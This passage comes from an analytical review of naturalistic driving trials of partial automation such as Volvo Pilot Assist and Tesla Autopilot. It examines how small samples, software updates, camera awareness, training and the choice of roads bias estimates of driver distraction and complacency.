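They still obtained 91 odds ratios. About 40 were significant at the 5% level, compared with the roughly five expected by chance if nothing had changed. The overall pattern is therefore unlikely to be pure noise. However, methods that adjust for repeated measurements of the same people tend to give confidence intervals that are too narrow when there are only ten people.

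The most important comparisons are less decisive than the count suggests. In the second fortnight, the odds ratio for any distraction with Pilot Assist, relative to manual driving, was 1.21 in group A (0.84 to 1.76), 3.32 in group B (2.03 to 5.45) and 1.34 in group C (0.69 to 2.59). Only group B's interval excludes 1, and group B's estimate depends on those 0.6 hours. Group C's raw percentages give an odds ratio of 2.2, well above the modeled 1.34, probably because a few drivers with many hours dominate the raw figure but have less weight in the model.

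Drivers also behaved differently across the three samples. With Pilot Assist in the second fortnight, group A handled phones and took both hands off the wheel more often than in manual driving. Group B hardly ever let go of the wheel and used electronics less than it had in the first fortnight, but ate and groomed more. In group C, the most common distractions with Pilot Assist were the phone and the car's own controls. The trial supports the claim that some drivers become much more distracted with partial automation, but it can't establish how many do, when the increase starts or what form the distraction usually takes.

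### Two cars and changing software

The three groups did not all drive with the same software. A dealer updated each S90 during routine service in June 2017 and again in July 2018. The researchers had not requested either update, and the dealer's documents had little detail about what had changed.

After the first update, a researcher on a test drive noticed that the steering function stayed on through more of the places where it used to drop out. The second update changed the hands-on-wheel warning by adding a picture of two hands, a change of color from amber to red, and increasingly insistent tones. Volvo also told the researchers that the updates let drivers steer more by hand before the lane centering became inactive.

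Group A drove before both updates, group B between them and group C after both. The researchers formed the groups for that reason, but other things changed as well:

- The first 20 drivers had to commute five days a week with at least 30 minutes of highway driving each way. The last nine had to commute three or four times a week and drive at least 100 highway miles.
- Groups A and B received training based largely on Volvo's own scripts, which stressed the limits of the systems. Group C's training stressed their benefits, and a researcher demonstrated them before the driver tried them.
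- Group C drove more than twice as many hours on limited-access roads as either of the other groups.
- Massachusetts was debating a ban on handheld phones, and news coverage of the debate may have influenced groups B and C.

Three groups allow only two independent comparisons, and there are at least five possible explanations for the differences. The 2024 version of the paper says the updates probably influenced behavior. In the 2025 version, Reagan and colleagues suggest that long exposure to roads where Pilot Assist works well may explain why group C was distracted so early. The trial cannot separate this effect from that of the training, in which group C was told more about the system's benefits. Group B had the improved steering but used Pilot Assist for only three hours in total, which gives some reason to doubt that better steering alone makes people use the system more.

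A software update can bias a study in either direction. Suppose drivers are distracted 20% of the time with the old version and 26% with a new one that steers more smoothly. If the update arrives halfway through a four-week loan, the researchers will see a rise of 6 points between the first two weeks and the last two, and may mistake it for growing complacency. If the new version instead has more insistent reminders that cut distraction to 14%, the update could hide a real increase of 6 points. Smoother steering may also reduce how much drivers need to check, in which case part of the rise would not be complacency.

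The Volvo updates were at least documented and took place between groups. Tesla updates its cars over the air, and Mueller and colleagues list 12 software versions installed in their study cars, nearly one for each of their 14 drivers. They did not examine whether behavior changed with the version.

Having few car models also limits a study, because two S90s have the same system. Russell and colleagues used ten cars, two each of five models, and combined the results across models. Some of those models kept the car centered, while others steered only when it approached a lane marking. Drivers of the same model experience the same quirks, so the formula for effective sample size applies again. If 5% of the variation in how drivers respond lies between models, 120 drivers divided evenly among five models provide about as much information as 56 drivers of randomly chosen models. Adding drivers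 without adding models could not raise that number above 100.

### Twelve lockouts from one driver

In the Tesla trial, 14 people who had never used partial automation borrowed a 2020 Model 3 for a month. Twelve were men. Autopilot detected whether their hands were on the wheel by measuring the turning force they applied. If it measured none, it showed an icon and a flashing blue light, then added one tone, and then two. If the driver still did not respond, it sounded a continuous tone, slowed the car and locked the driver out of automated steering for the rest of the trip.

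Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 attention reminders, 3,786 of which stopped at the silent first stage. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of first-stage reminders rose by 26% and the rate of reminders that escalated fell by 64%. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share they spent looking down or over the shoulder rose by 9 points. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how long they could disengage before the warnings became unpleasant.

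Their statistical models allowed each driver to have a different overall rate of reminders, but assumed that the rate changed over time in the same proportion for everyone. With only 14 drivers, this assumption could make the estimate look much more precise than it is. The 95% interval for the 26% increase runs from 15% to 38%. If the proportional change varied between drivers with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the logarithmic scale, most drivers' changes would lie within a factor of about 1.5 of the typical one, and the interval would widen to between a 2% fall and a 62% rise. The number of reminders did vary widely between drivers, with a mean of 276 and a standard deviation of 381.

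The 16 lockouts were even more unevenly distributed, with all of them coming from four drivers, who had 12, 2, 1 and 1. The overall rate was 1.3 per 1,000 Autopilot miles. If the driver with 12 lockouts covered an average share of the miles, the rate for the other 13 drivers was 0.35 per 1,000, about a quarter of the overall rate. Even if that driver covered 3,000 miles, the others' rate would be only 0.44.

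Russell and colleagues found that, among drivers whose hands were off the wheel when a reminder began, the time taken to put a hand back fell significantly over the four weeks. The trend disappeared after the researchers removed four first-week reminders, each from a different driver. Researchers often drop extreme cases when they have an independent reason, and here video showed that the four drivers were watching the road and deliberately waiting to see what the car would do, so their slow responses were not lapses of attention.

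There is no comparable reason to drop the Tesla driver, and doing so would mean assuming that no such drivers exist, which is false. But keeping this driver at full weight means assuming that one driver in 14 is like this, which the trial only weakly supports. With one such driver among 14, the 95% interval for their share of all drivers runs from about 0.2% to 34%.

The average lockout rate depends heavily on the share of drivers who are extreme. Suppose ordinary drivers average 0.3 lockouts a month, as the trial's other 13 drivers did, and extreme drivers average 12. The population average is then about 0.4 a month if 1% of drivers are extreme and about 2.6 if 20% are. The trial's average was 1.1.

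Small trials will also disagree with one another for this reason, even if they are all run correctly. If 1% of drivers are extreme, 87% of trials with 14 drivers will include none of them and will understate complacency as measured by lockouts. The other 13% will include at least one and will overstate it by a large margin.

The extreme driver is better treated as evidence of how unevenly drivers behave than as part of an average. Mueller and colleagues had expected few or no lockouts, and one driver's repeated lockouts are enough to show that some people will repeatedly ignore a long series of warnings. Ten of the 14 drivers had no lockout, and three of the other four tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip.

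The data are much weaker on how lockouts affect behavior. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to four, two and one in the following weeks, but one person accounted for 12 of the 16, so the decline largely reflects how a single driver learned. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their analysis. IIHS's news article about the trial, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, quotes Mueller calling escalating reminders "very effective" in getting drivers to change their behavior. That conclusion is too firm for a trial of 14 people with no comparison group that drove without the reminders.

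It is also unclear how inattentive the drivers were before a lockout. Coders could not tell where the driver was looking in 11 of the 16 cases. In eight of the nine cases with usable video of the hands, the driver was already touching the wheel when the first warning appeared. A hand resting on the wheel may not apply enough force for the sensor to detect.

### What the NHTSA study can rule out

Russell and colleagues followed 120 drivers, who had five crashes and 66 near-crashes in 216,585 miles. All five crashes were minor, with no injury or visible damage. The researchers found no statistical relationship between the rate of these events and the use of automation (p = 0.68).

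| Mode | Crashes | Near-crashes | Miles | Events per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed control both on | 1 | 12 | 70,340 | 0.18 |
| One of them on | 0 | 11 | 50,454 | 0.22 |
| Neither on, above 40 mph | 0 | 7 | 42,431 | 0.16 |
| Neither on, below 40 mph | 4 | 36 | 53,360 | 0.75 |

More than half of the events happened at low speed without automation, so they are of little use for estimating its effect. The useful comparison is between 13 events with both functions on and seven with neither on above 40 mph. The event rate was 1.12 times as high with the automation on as without it. An exact 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.4 to 3.3, and accounting for some drivers having several events would widen it.

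The study can therefore rule out that partial automation quadruples the rate of crashes and near-crashes, but not that it doubles or halves it. Even if the two observed rates were identical, researchers would need about 100 events in these two modes, instead of 20, to rule out a 50% increase. The study's recruitment rules made this harder, because drivers with clean records probably have fewer crashes and near-crashes.

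Crashes alone are even less informative. In the only crash classified as occurring with both functions on, the driver had entered a bus lane and braked before hitting a toll gate. No injury crash occurred in 70,340 automated miles, which puts the 95% upper limit on the injury crash rate at about one per 23,000 miles. At that rate, someone driving 12,000 miles a year would have an injury crash about every two years, so the limit rules out only intolerably high injury crash rates.

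Near-crashes are also an uncertain substitute for crashes when automation is on. In nine of the 12 near-crashes with both functions active, the driver braked hard behind another vehicle. Russell and colleagues note that the car might have resolved some of these situations without the driver. If so, the count includes alert drivers who were merely impatient with the automation.

In the study's other well-known null result, Russell and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between activation and secondary tasks. Drivers did at least one such task in 59.9% of the samples with both functions on and in 66.0% of those with neither on. After adjustment for traffic, weather and other conditions, the p-value was 0.0506, so close to the conventional threshold of 0.05 that the result is weak evidence of no difference. In the larger set of video that Dunn and colleagues took from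 the same drivers, the drop in secondary tasks was significant.

In a smaller part of the NHTSA project, another 48 people drove a Tesla for about four hours on a set interstate route. They also did secondary tasks less often with both functions on (64.7% of samples) than with neither on (72.7%; p = 0.0512). Combining the two p-values by Fisher's method, a standard way to pool independent tests, gives 0.018. Each result just missed significance, but together they are fairly good evidence of a difference.

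These newcomers were not necessarily more attentive in every respect. During secondary tasks, their eyes were off the road 13.2% of the time with both functions on and 11.7% with neither on, a difference that was also not significant (p = 0.11).

The results for reminders are more reassuring. In 331 of the 449 reminders sampled, the driver already had a hand on the wheel when the reminder began. In the other 118, the driver reacted within five seconds 95 times, after 0.94 seconds on average. But this average excludes the 23 cases in which the driver did not react within five seconds, so it understates how long drivers took to react.

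### Larger trials

Newer studies have more drivers or combine several sets of data. In May 2026, Klauer and colleagues published results from four naturalistic data sets, covering drivers with and without experience of partial automation as well as drivers of cars without it. Drivers did secondary tasks significantly more often, and for a significantly larger share of the time, when partial automation was on than when it was available but off. The newcomers in the NHTSA study did the opposite, while the experienced owners whom Dunn and colleagues studied also showed an increase.

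The larger body of data makes it less likely that the increase is due to who happened to be in one small sample, but it does not show how much the extra tasks affect risk. Slides from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *Exploring Driver Adaptation to L2 System Features* caution that a related analysis did not assess risk, and that the same task may carry a different risk when the automation is on.

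The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's project with more than 230 drivers will examine crashes and near-crashes directly, and whether drivers switch the automation on when they already plan to do something distracting. If each driver covers 12,000 miles a year for the full 18 months, and 15% of those miles are automated, the recordings will include about 620,000 automated miles. That is nearly nine times as many as in the NHTSA study, and could be enough to detect or exclude a 50% increase in near-crashes.

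NHTSA is also collecting new naturalistic data, which it intends to make public. In a presentation of the project, Fincannon and Weaver describe 144 participants, 48 each in Seattle, Denver and Washington, D.C., and 18 months of data collection. The six models include mass-market cars such as the Honda CR-V and Subaru Outback, and the researchers aim for a representative cross-section of drivers. If, as assumed earlier, the effect of automation has a standard deviation of 10 points across drivers, 144 drivers would give a margin of about ±1.6 points for the overall change. If the drivers are divided evenly among the models, each model will have only 24 drivers and a margin of about ±4 points, so modest differences between systems will still be hard to detect.

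A third study is further from producing results. NHTSA (2025) sought approval for research on cars that monitor the driver, with up to 264 participants divided between focus groups and on-road drives. The agency was still inviting public comments on the study in spring 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Seeks Feedback on Driver Monitoring System Study Forms* (2026).

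## Cameras, training and the first weeks

Drivers in all camera studies know they are being filmed, so they may drive more carefully than usual, at least at first. Larger trials will not solve this problem. If drivers take more of this extra care with the automation on than off, the study will understate complacency.

### Sources of restraint

Drivers who joined SHRP 2, a US naturalistic study designed for up to 3,100 participants, had to consent to video and other recording whenever anyone used their car, and on any trips they made in another participant's car. Researchers try to make such equipment easy to forget. SHRP 2 put its four cameras in a unit of about 4 by 5 inches near the rear-view mirror, where drivers would barely notice it. But the unit had a button for marking incidents, which may have reminded drivers of the study.

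Drivers in loaned-car trials may be more cautious for other reasons. They may worry about damaging someone else's car. They also usually meet a researcher before they start, and a driver who has just heard a long explanation of the system's limits can guess what the study is about.

How much a camera restrains drivers probably depends on who will see the recording and what they might do about it. *Learning to Drive Safely*, a review of research on learner drivers, describes a trial in which young drivers first drove for a month with a camera-based recorder that gave no feedback. The researchers then turned on a light that blinked after abrupt maneuvers, and for one group they also sent feedback to the parents. Abrupt maneuvers fell immediately in that group. The review concludes, however, that a warning alone does not seem to change how novice teenagers drive. By this logic, confidential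 research video should restrain drivers less than video that a parent or employer will see.

### The first hour of the 100-Car study

The claim that drivers soon forget the cameras goes back at least to the 100-Car study, which recorded ordinary driving around Washington, D.C., before partial automation was on sale. Virginia Tech (2005) reported that the equipment seemed to have little effect on driving patterns after the first hour.

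*The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) tested whether cameras made drivers more careful at first by counting crashes, near-crashes and less serious incidents in each of the first 50 hours that people drove an instrumented car. If they did, the counts should start low and then rise. Most participants drove their own cars, and the rest drove leased cars that the study supplied.

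| Hour of driving | Events per private car | Events per leased car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Average of hours 1 to 50 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

The first hour had the fewest events overall, and Dingus and colleagues concluded that drivers were more careful at first but that the effect appeared to wear off after an hour. The evidence for this is weak. The fourth hour was nearly as quiet as the first, and there is no obvious reason why drivers would have remembered the cameras then. The 50 hours contained 974 events, or about 19 an hour across all the cars, so chance alone would make the hourly counts vary considerably. The statistical analysis compared leased cars with private ones and did not test the first hour against later hours. The report also gives identical hourly averages for all drivers and for a subset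 of younger drivers, so one table is probably wrong.

Six drivers had at least ten hours of data in both their own car and a leased one. Together they had 27 events over the 20 hours (ten in each car), with none in the first hour in either car. If events were equally likely in every hour, the chance of having none in either first hour would be about 6% (0.9 to the power of 27).

A bigger limitation is that the test counted events rather than glances or secondary tasks. A driver who keeps a phone in a pocket for three months because of the camera may still have about as many near-crashes as before. Coders recorded detailed glance data only for crashes and near-crashes, so the study could not show how quickly drivers resumed looking away during uneventful driving.

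The data for the full year are also ambiguous. Events per 1,000 miles rose from 2.9 in the first four weeks to 4.3 in weeks 41 to 50 for private cars, and from 4.1 to 5.5 for leased cars. Drivers whose restraint faded over months would produce this pattern, but Dingus and colleagues noticed that recorded mileage fell over the year and suspected that the rise might be an artifact of how they processed the data.

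The results from Dingus and colleagues cast doubt on the idea that people take extra care of a borrowed car. Some participants switched from their own car to a leased one near the end of the study. Over matched weeks within the first four weeks in each car, they had 149 events in the leased cars and 91 in their own. Dingus and colleagues suggest that drivers took more risks because they did not have to pay for repairs or insurance. But all of these participants drove the leased car second, so part of the difference could be due to drivers becoming less restrained the longer they were filmed.

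Hidden recording keeps drivers unaware of the camera. Boyce and Geller, in *A technology to measure multiple driving behaviors without self-report or participant reactivity*, secretly videotaped 61 people driving 22 miles in normal traffic. The drivers thought the study was about following directions and reading maps. Because the researchers filmed all 61 covertly, the study cannot show how much an announced camera would have changed their driving. The drivers also still knew they were taking part in research.

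Researchers could test directly whether knowing about the camera changes drivers' behavior by telling only a random half of them about it, but secretly filming people for weeks would be hard to justify. A more practical option is to use signals the car already records. If an owner's car logs attention reminders, researchers could compare the rate before and after installing their cameras.

### Complacency or fading awareness

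This uncertainty matters most when distraction rises during a trial. If drivers handle their phones more in the fourth week than in the first, they may be relying more on the automation, or they may have stopped thinking about the camera.

Manual driving in the same weeks can help separate these explanations, because the camera records that too. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in manual driving from the change with the automation on:

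D = (on, later − on, earlier) − (manual, later − manual, earlier)

If restraint fades by F_on points with the automation on and by F_manual points in manual driving, D equals the automation-specific change in distraction plus F_on − F_manual. When restraint fades equally in both modes, the last two terms cancel and D measures only the automation-specific change.

For the Volvo trial, the calculation uses the rates of visual-manual distraction that Reagan and colleagues report for each fortnight.

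| Group | Change with Pilot Assist | Change in manual driving | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.7% to 18.8% (+13.1) | 12.1% to 16.8% (+4.7) | +8.4 points |
| B | 7.4% to 24.7% (+17.3) | 12.8% to 9.6% (−3.2) | +20.5 points |
| C | 31.8% to 33.7% (+1.9) | 15.2% to 18.7% (+3.5) | −1.6 points |

In Reagan and colleagues' models, the odds of distraction during manual driving rose by 39% in group A and 53% in group C, and both increases were statistically significant. This could be because drivers' initial restraint faded over several weeks, though they may also have become more comfortable in an unfamiliar car. In either case, a study without manual driving for comparison would have attributed group A's whole 13.1-point rise to automation, even though a rise more than a third as large also occurred in manual driving.

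The remaining 8.4 points are weak evidence that group A's behavior changed in a way specific to Pilot Assist. The 95% interval for the change in group A's odds of distraction with Pilot Assist runs from a 4% fall to an elevenfold rise, even before subtracting the change in manual driving. Group B's result is larger and harder to explain by fading restraint, since group B became slightly less distracted in manual driving. But it depends on 0.6 hours of Pilot Assist use in the second fortnight.

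The same calculation for ACC, which the same cameras recorded, gives a rough idea of how noisy these figures are. The differences are −2.5 points for group A, +4.8 for group B and −4.3 for group C. Some of this could be a real effect of ACC, but the lack of a consistent direction suggests that chance can easily produce differences of 4 or 5 points. Group A's difference of 8.4 points is not far outside that range.

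Group C drivers were distracted 16.6 points more with Pilot Assist than in manual driving in the first fortnight, and 15.0 points more in the second. This change of −1.6 points shows no growth in complacency over the trial, but it does not rule out complacency that was present from the start. Fading awareness of the camera cannot explain the initial gap. If the camera initially restrained drivers more with Pilot Assist on, the true gap was even larger.

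*Exploring Driver Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation (L2)*, by Klauer, Han and colleagues, provides better evidence that distraction grows with use of the automation. They reanalyzed data on the 82 of Russell and colleagues' 120 newcomers who had used automated steering and speed control together for more than three hours. Coders looked for secondary tasks that earlier research had linked to crashes, such as texting. As drivers gained experience, these tasks became more common with the automation on and less common when it was available but off. The difference between the two trends was statistically significant (p = 0.005). If drivers had only been losing their initial restraint, the tasks should have become more common in both conditions.

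This also adds to the earlier finding that these newcomers did fewer secondary tasks with the automation on. A four-week average can hide an increase in the riskiest tasks. However, only drivers who used the automation for more than eight hours could contribute to the last stage of the analysis. If heavy users were always more distracted with it on, the change in who was in the sample would explain part of the trend.

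### When restraint does not fade equally

The assumption of equal fading is most likely to fail because drivers know that the researchers are interested in the automation and may behave especially well when it is on. Suppose the camera initially reduces distraction by 8 points with the automation on and by 2 points in manual driving, and both effects disappear by the third week. D will be +6 points even if the drivers' underlying habits have not changed. The trial will understate the level of complacency in the first two weeks and then overstate its growth.

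A new system can also make drivers watchful whether or not there is a camera. They may keep looking up because they do not yet know how the car handles a curve. The later decline in this watchfulness is specific to automation, so D correctly includes it. But D cannot separate complacency from a reasonable easing of attention by drivers who have learned what the system does well.

The calculation above assumes that restraint fades equally in both modes, measured in percentage points. If distraction would instead have changed by the same proportion in both modes, the unexplained change becomes +10.9 points for group A, +19.2 for group B and −5.4 for group C. The signs stay the same, so the broad pattern holds here, but the choice of assumption could change it when the two modes start from very different levels.

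Comparing fortnights can also miss restraint that disappears quickly. Group A's first fortnight includes only about two hours of analyzed driving per person, so one cautious hour could noticeably lower the early distraction figures. Daily results for each driver would show whether distraction jumped after the first trip or rose gradually.

### What training does to newcomers

Training affects how people drive with the automation on far more than how they drive manually, so subtracting a manual-driving baseline does not remove the effect of training. Borrowers in the Volvo trial had about 90 minutes of individual instruction, ending with a drive on a limited-access road with a researcher present. Mueller and colleagues describe similar preparation for the Tesla borrowers, who had 30 minutes of instruction in a stationary car and an hour on the road. Many buyers receive much less instruction,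 or none.

Suppose automation raises distraction by a constant 12 points in untrained buyers, and that training on the system's limits reduces this increase by 5 points at first but by only 2 after a month. Researchers who study trained newcomers for a month will then measure an increase of 7 points at the start and 10 at the end. They will underestimate untrained buyers' complacency throughout, and may attribute the 3-point rise to growing complacency rather than to the fading effect of the training.

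Training may instead make people trust a system sooner than they would have on their own, if the researcher demonstrates it and emphasizes its benefits. Volvo group C, which had this kind of training, was by far the most distracted with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, but its software and commuting also differed from the other groups'. Randomly assigning drivers to training that stresses either limits or benefits would isolate the effect at little extra cost.

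### Weeks in the trial and hours of use

A four-week loan may involve very little automated driving. In the NHTSA study, 38 of the 120 drivers used the automation too little to be included in the analysis. Klauer and colleagues divide experience into under three hours of use, three to eight hours, and more than eight. They expected behavior to change fastest at the beginning, as it does when people learn other skills.

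The Volvo borrowers had even less experience with automation. In the driving that Reagan and colleagues analyzed, Pilot Assist was on for an average of about 16 minutes per driver in group A, 18 minutes in group B and 2.9 hours in group C. Drivers may also have used it on other roads, but on these figures the average driver in all three groups was still in the first stage after a month. A settled habit seems very unlikely to have formed in 16 minutes of use, which is another reason to suspect that fading restraint or chance contributed to group A's increase.

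Suppose drivers using the automation are distracted 10% of the time at first and 25% eventually, and that every five hours of use closes half of the remaining gap. They would be distracted 10.5% of the time after 16 minutes, 15% after 2.9 hours and 20% after eight hours. A trial that ended at any of these points would understate long-term distraction, and a 16-minute trial would miss almost all of the increase.

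Longer trials help mainly if people use the automation during them. The Utah drives allowed six weeks of familiarization, and other trials have lasted up to eight weeks. But a commuter who uses the system for half an hour a week would have only four hours of experience after eight weeks. Reporting results by hours of use as well as by week would make trials easier to compare.

Not every risky habit becomes stronger with experience. Klauer and colleagues found that newcomers drove 4.6 mph faster on average with the automation on than when it was available but off, while experienced owners drove 2.7 mph faster. The newcomers and experienced owners were different people in different cars, so this does not show that the effect shrinks over time, but a short trial could bias estimates of speeding and texting in opposite directions.

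### Cameras in ordinary cars

Some cars, as Mueller and colleagues note, track the driver's eyes or head with a camera, so their owners are now watched during normal driving. A study of these cars with no camera at all would not represent ordinary use. The relevant comparison is between driving with only the car's own monitoring and driving with the researchers' cameras as well.

A production car's monitoring system can issue a reminder within seconds, often without anyone seeing the images, whereas a research camera usually has no immediate consequence, but a person may later watch the driver texting. Drivers who are used to production monitoring may therefore still be embarrassed by a research camera. Findings also may not apply to cars with different monitoring. The Model 3s in the Tesla trial had cameras facing the driver, but Autopilot did not use them for monitoring at the time, so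 drivers could look away without a reminder as long as they applied enough force to the wheel.

### Misuse in front of the camera

Serious misuse still occurs on camera. One driver who borrowed a Tesla had 12 lockouts in a month. In Volvo group C, one driver repeatedly took both hands off the wheel for more than 20 seconds at over 55 mph while the automated steering was off, and sometimes steered with a leg. The 100-Car recordings include severe drowsiness, impairment and aggressive driving.

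These cases show that cameras do not restrain everyone. They are also good evidence that such behavior happens in ordinary driving, because awareness of a camera is more likely to suppress it than to cause it. They are much less useful for estimating how common milder distraction is, since they come from the drivers whom cameras affect least. Suppose ten drivers would each normally spend 10% of their driving time on the phone, and the camera makes eight of them stop completely. The recordings will still contain many examples of phone use, but the average will be 2% instead of 10%.

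## Easy roads and chosen moments

Even if drivers never noticed the camera, it would record automation only where the system works and when drivers choose to use it. Partial automation works best on highways, and drivers tend to switch it on when driving is easy. Analysts then discard video they cannot code or do not need. A study's automated miles may therefore come from easier driving than its manual miles, and the hardest driving may be missing altogether.

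### What analysts keep

In the Volvo trial, Reagan and colleagues analyzed only driving on limited-access roads at over 25 mph, and excluded video too dark or otherwise too poor to code. They note that limited-access roads carry about a third of the miles traveled in the United States, so the trial provides no direct evidence about the other two-thirds. Drivers could switch on Pilot Assist on other roads too, although Volvo's manual described it as mainly for long highway trips in an even flow of traffic.

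Limiting a study to highways may change its average over automated miles only a little, because drivers probably cover most of those miles on highways. The limit also makes the comparison with manual driving fairer, because it excludes manual driving on city streets.

The smaller exclusions, such as night driving, could matter more. Suppose automation raises distraction by 4 points in daylight and 10 points after dark, and a fifth of automated miles are after dark. The true average increase is 5.2 points, so a study limited to daylight would find 4 points and understate complacency. If drivers are warier at night and the increase after dark is only 1 point, the true average is 3.4 points and the same study would overstate complacency.

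The 25 mph cutoff removes most traffic jams, and slow traffic can change the result considerably. In *Evaluation of Eyes Off Road During L2 Activation on Uncontrolled Access Roadways*, Anderson, Glaser and Klauer (2024) coded 771 half-minute segments of surface-street driving by 12 Tesla owners. ACC and lane centering were both on in 439 segments and both off in 332. The longest glance away from straight ahead averaged 1.79 seconds with the automation on and 1.12 seconds with it off, a difference of 0.67 seconds. When the researchers excluded driving at under 0.5 mph, the difference fell to 0.45 seconds, so about a third of the original gap came from cars that were nearly stationary. Excluding them corrects a bias if looking at a phone at a standstill doesn't count as complacency, but creates one if it does.

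Reagan and colleagues also excluded the moments when Pilot Assist was switched on but temporarily inactive. These made up 0.7% of the driving, or about an hour, which they considered too little to matter. But drivers used active Pilot Assist for only 31.5 hours, so the excluded time equals about 3% of that. It also includes moments when the automated steering had stopped working and the driver may not have noticed. Looking away is probably more dangerous at those moments than when the steering is working.

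Wang and Zhou discarded much more, 62% of their takeovers, including those that led into a stop at a red light. That makes sense in a study of how drivers brake behind another vehicle. But a car that cannot stop for a red light depends entirely on its driver to do so, so some of the discarded takeovers would be the most useful for studying supervision in cities.

### How the mix of roads creates an effect

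Automated and manual driving also differ because drivers choose where to use automation. *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet* (Perez and colleagues, 2024), a study of 47 vehicles, reported that drivers used partial automation mostly on motorways. In trips that included automated driving, the system was active for an average of 7.2 minutes out of 22.8, or about 32% of the time. The automated part of a typical trip is therefore mostly on motorways, while the manual part also includes the streets at either end.

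This can create an apparent effect even if automation changes nothing. Suppose drivers look away from the road 25% of the time on highways and 12% of the time in cities, whether or not the automation is on. If 95% of automated driving and 40% of manual driving is on highways, the overall averages are:

- Automated: 0.95 × 25 + 0.05 × 12 = 24.35%
- Manual: 0.40 × 25 + 0.60 × 12 = 17.20%

Drivers appear to look away 7.15 points more with the automation on, and the study overstates complacency by that amount. This false effect is the difference in highway share between driving with the automation on and off (0.55), multiplied by the difference in looking away between highways and cities (13 points). If drivers looked away more in cities than on highways, the study would understate complacency instead.

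Researchers can remove the bias by calculating a separate average for each road type and weighting those averages by the same road mix for both modes. With the automated mix of 95% highway, both modes average 24.35%. With the manual mix of 40% highway, both average 17.20%.

The choice of road mix matters when automation's effect differs between roads. Suppose automation makes drivers look away 4 points more on highways and 10 points more in cities. The unadjusted gap is then 11.45 points, of which 7.15 are still due to the roads. Weighting both automated and manual driving to the road mix of automated driving gives 4.3 points, the average effect over the miles people now drive with automation. Weighting both to the road mix of manual driving gives 7.6 points, which is closer to what would happen if people used automation everywhere they now drive manually.

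The real bias may be smaller than in this example. Anderson and colleagues found that the Tesla owners looked somewhere other than straight ahead 19.6% of the time on surface streets and 24.2% on limited-access roads, averaged over both modes. With that difference of 4.6 points and the same highway shares as before, the false effect would be about 2.5 points. If only glances unrelated to driving are counted, the difference between roads falls to 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant, and the false effect falls to 0.8. An error of 2.5 points would still be serious in a study trying to detect an increase of 4.

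Anderson and colleagues' main figure also depends on weighting. They report that owners looked away from straight ahead for 2.3 seconds longer per half-minute with the automation on. This average gives equal weight to plain stretches of street, driving straight through intersections, and turns. But turns made up only 11% of the automated segments, and automation made almost no difference in them. Weighting the three situations by their share of the automated segments raises the increase to 2.8 seconds. The weighted figure is still not quite an average over ordinary driving, because the researchers chose segments partly to get enough of each situation.

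Reweighting works only if researchers know the type of road and have data from both modes on each type. The Mercedes-Benz test-fleet records used in *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025), for example, contain no information about the surroundings. Small samples are also a problem. If a study has 30 hours of automated driving and 5% of it is in cities, the city estimate depends on an hour and a half of data. Giving that estimate 60% of the weight would replace a known bias with a lot of random error.

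### Traffic and mood at the moment of engagement

Driving conditions can vary widely even on the same highway. In the naturalistic part of the research sponsored by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, drivers used partial automation more than 70% of the time, but less often when driving was more demanding. Demanding driving therefore makes up a larger share of manual driving than of automated driving.

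Suppose drivers on a highway look away 28% of the time in light traffic and 16% in heavy traffic, again regardless of automation. If 80% of automated highway driving and 50% of manual highway driving is in light traffic, drivers look away an average of 25.6% of the time with automation and 22.0% without it. Restricting the study to highways does not remove this false effect of 3.6 points.

Matching automated and manual driving by time of day, a common precaution, may not help much, because Perez and colleagues found no sizeable differences in time of day or calendar date between automated driving and driving in general. Speed and the distance to the car ahead are better guides to traffic. To study what precedes a takeover, Wang and Zhou looked at moments when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead. They compared moments when the driver took over with similar ones when the automation stayed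 on, taking both from the same drives and at similar starting speeds. This rules out many differences between roads and drivers, but the comparison is about takeovers, not glances.

Klauer and colleagues counted manual driving only when the automation was available. This excludes places where the system could not have operated, but it does not account for why drivers chose not to use it. A driver may switch it off after seeing brake lights ahead, or leave it off because a passenger dislikes it. Only the first reason is related to how much attention the road requires.

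Drivers' intentions are harder still to adjust for. Suppose a driver spends six minutes a week on the phone during five hours of highway driving, whether or not the car has automation. After buying a car with automation, the driver uses it for half of those hours and saves five of the six minutes for when it is on. Phone use is now 3.3% of the time with automation on and 0.7% with it off, a gap of 2.7 points, although the total has not changed. A study that attributed the whole gap to automation would overstate complacency, although it would correctly show when the phone use happens.

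Fatigue can work the same way. Drivers who turn on the automation because they are already tired will look less alert with it on, even if it has no effect on alertness.

Researchers could remove the driver's choice by deciding at random, before each trip, whether the driver may use the automation. Traffic and mood would then be similar in both modes on average. Instructed drives also remove this choice, but they usually dictate the route too, whereas random assignment by trip would let drivers keep their own. It would also make some people use automation when they normally would not, so the result would describe a slightly different set of miles from those in ordinary use.

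### Miles that do not test the driver

Choosing easy moments can also make drivers look safer than they would be elsewhere. On a quiet highway, the automation may run for hours without a mistake that the driver has to catch, in which case an inattentive driver will arrive as safely as an attentive one.

Suppose a system makes one such mistake, without any warning, every 10,000 highway miles. At the trial's average speed, the Volvo drivers covered about 2,000 miles with Pilot Assist, so there is an 82% chance that none of them would have encountered one. The 70,340 automated miles that Russell and colleagues recorded for NHTSA would include about seven. Even if drivers failed to catch 30% of these mistakes, there is a 12% chance that the study would have recorded no such failures. If the system instead needed the driver's help every 50 miles in a city, 2,000 miles would provide about 40 tests.

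Situations that really tested drivers were rare in the NHTSA study, and most drivers never had a near-crash with both functions on. Sheldon reports that none of the cars' requests for the driver to intervene was associated with a crash or near-crash. This is reassuring about those requests, but it provides little evidence of how drivers would respond if the car failed to recognize a hazard and gave no warning.

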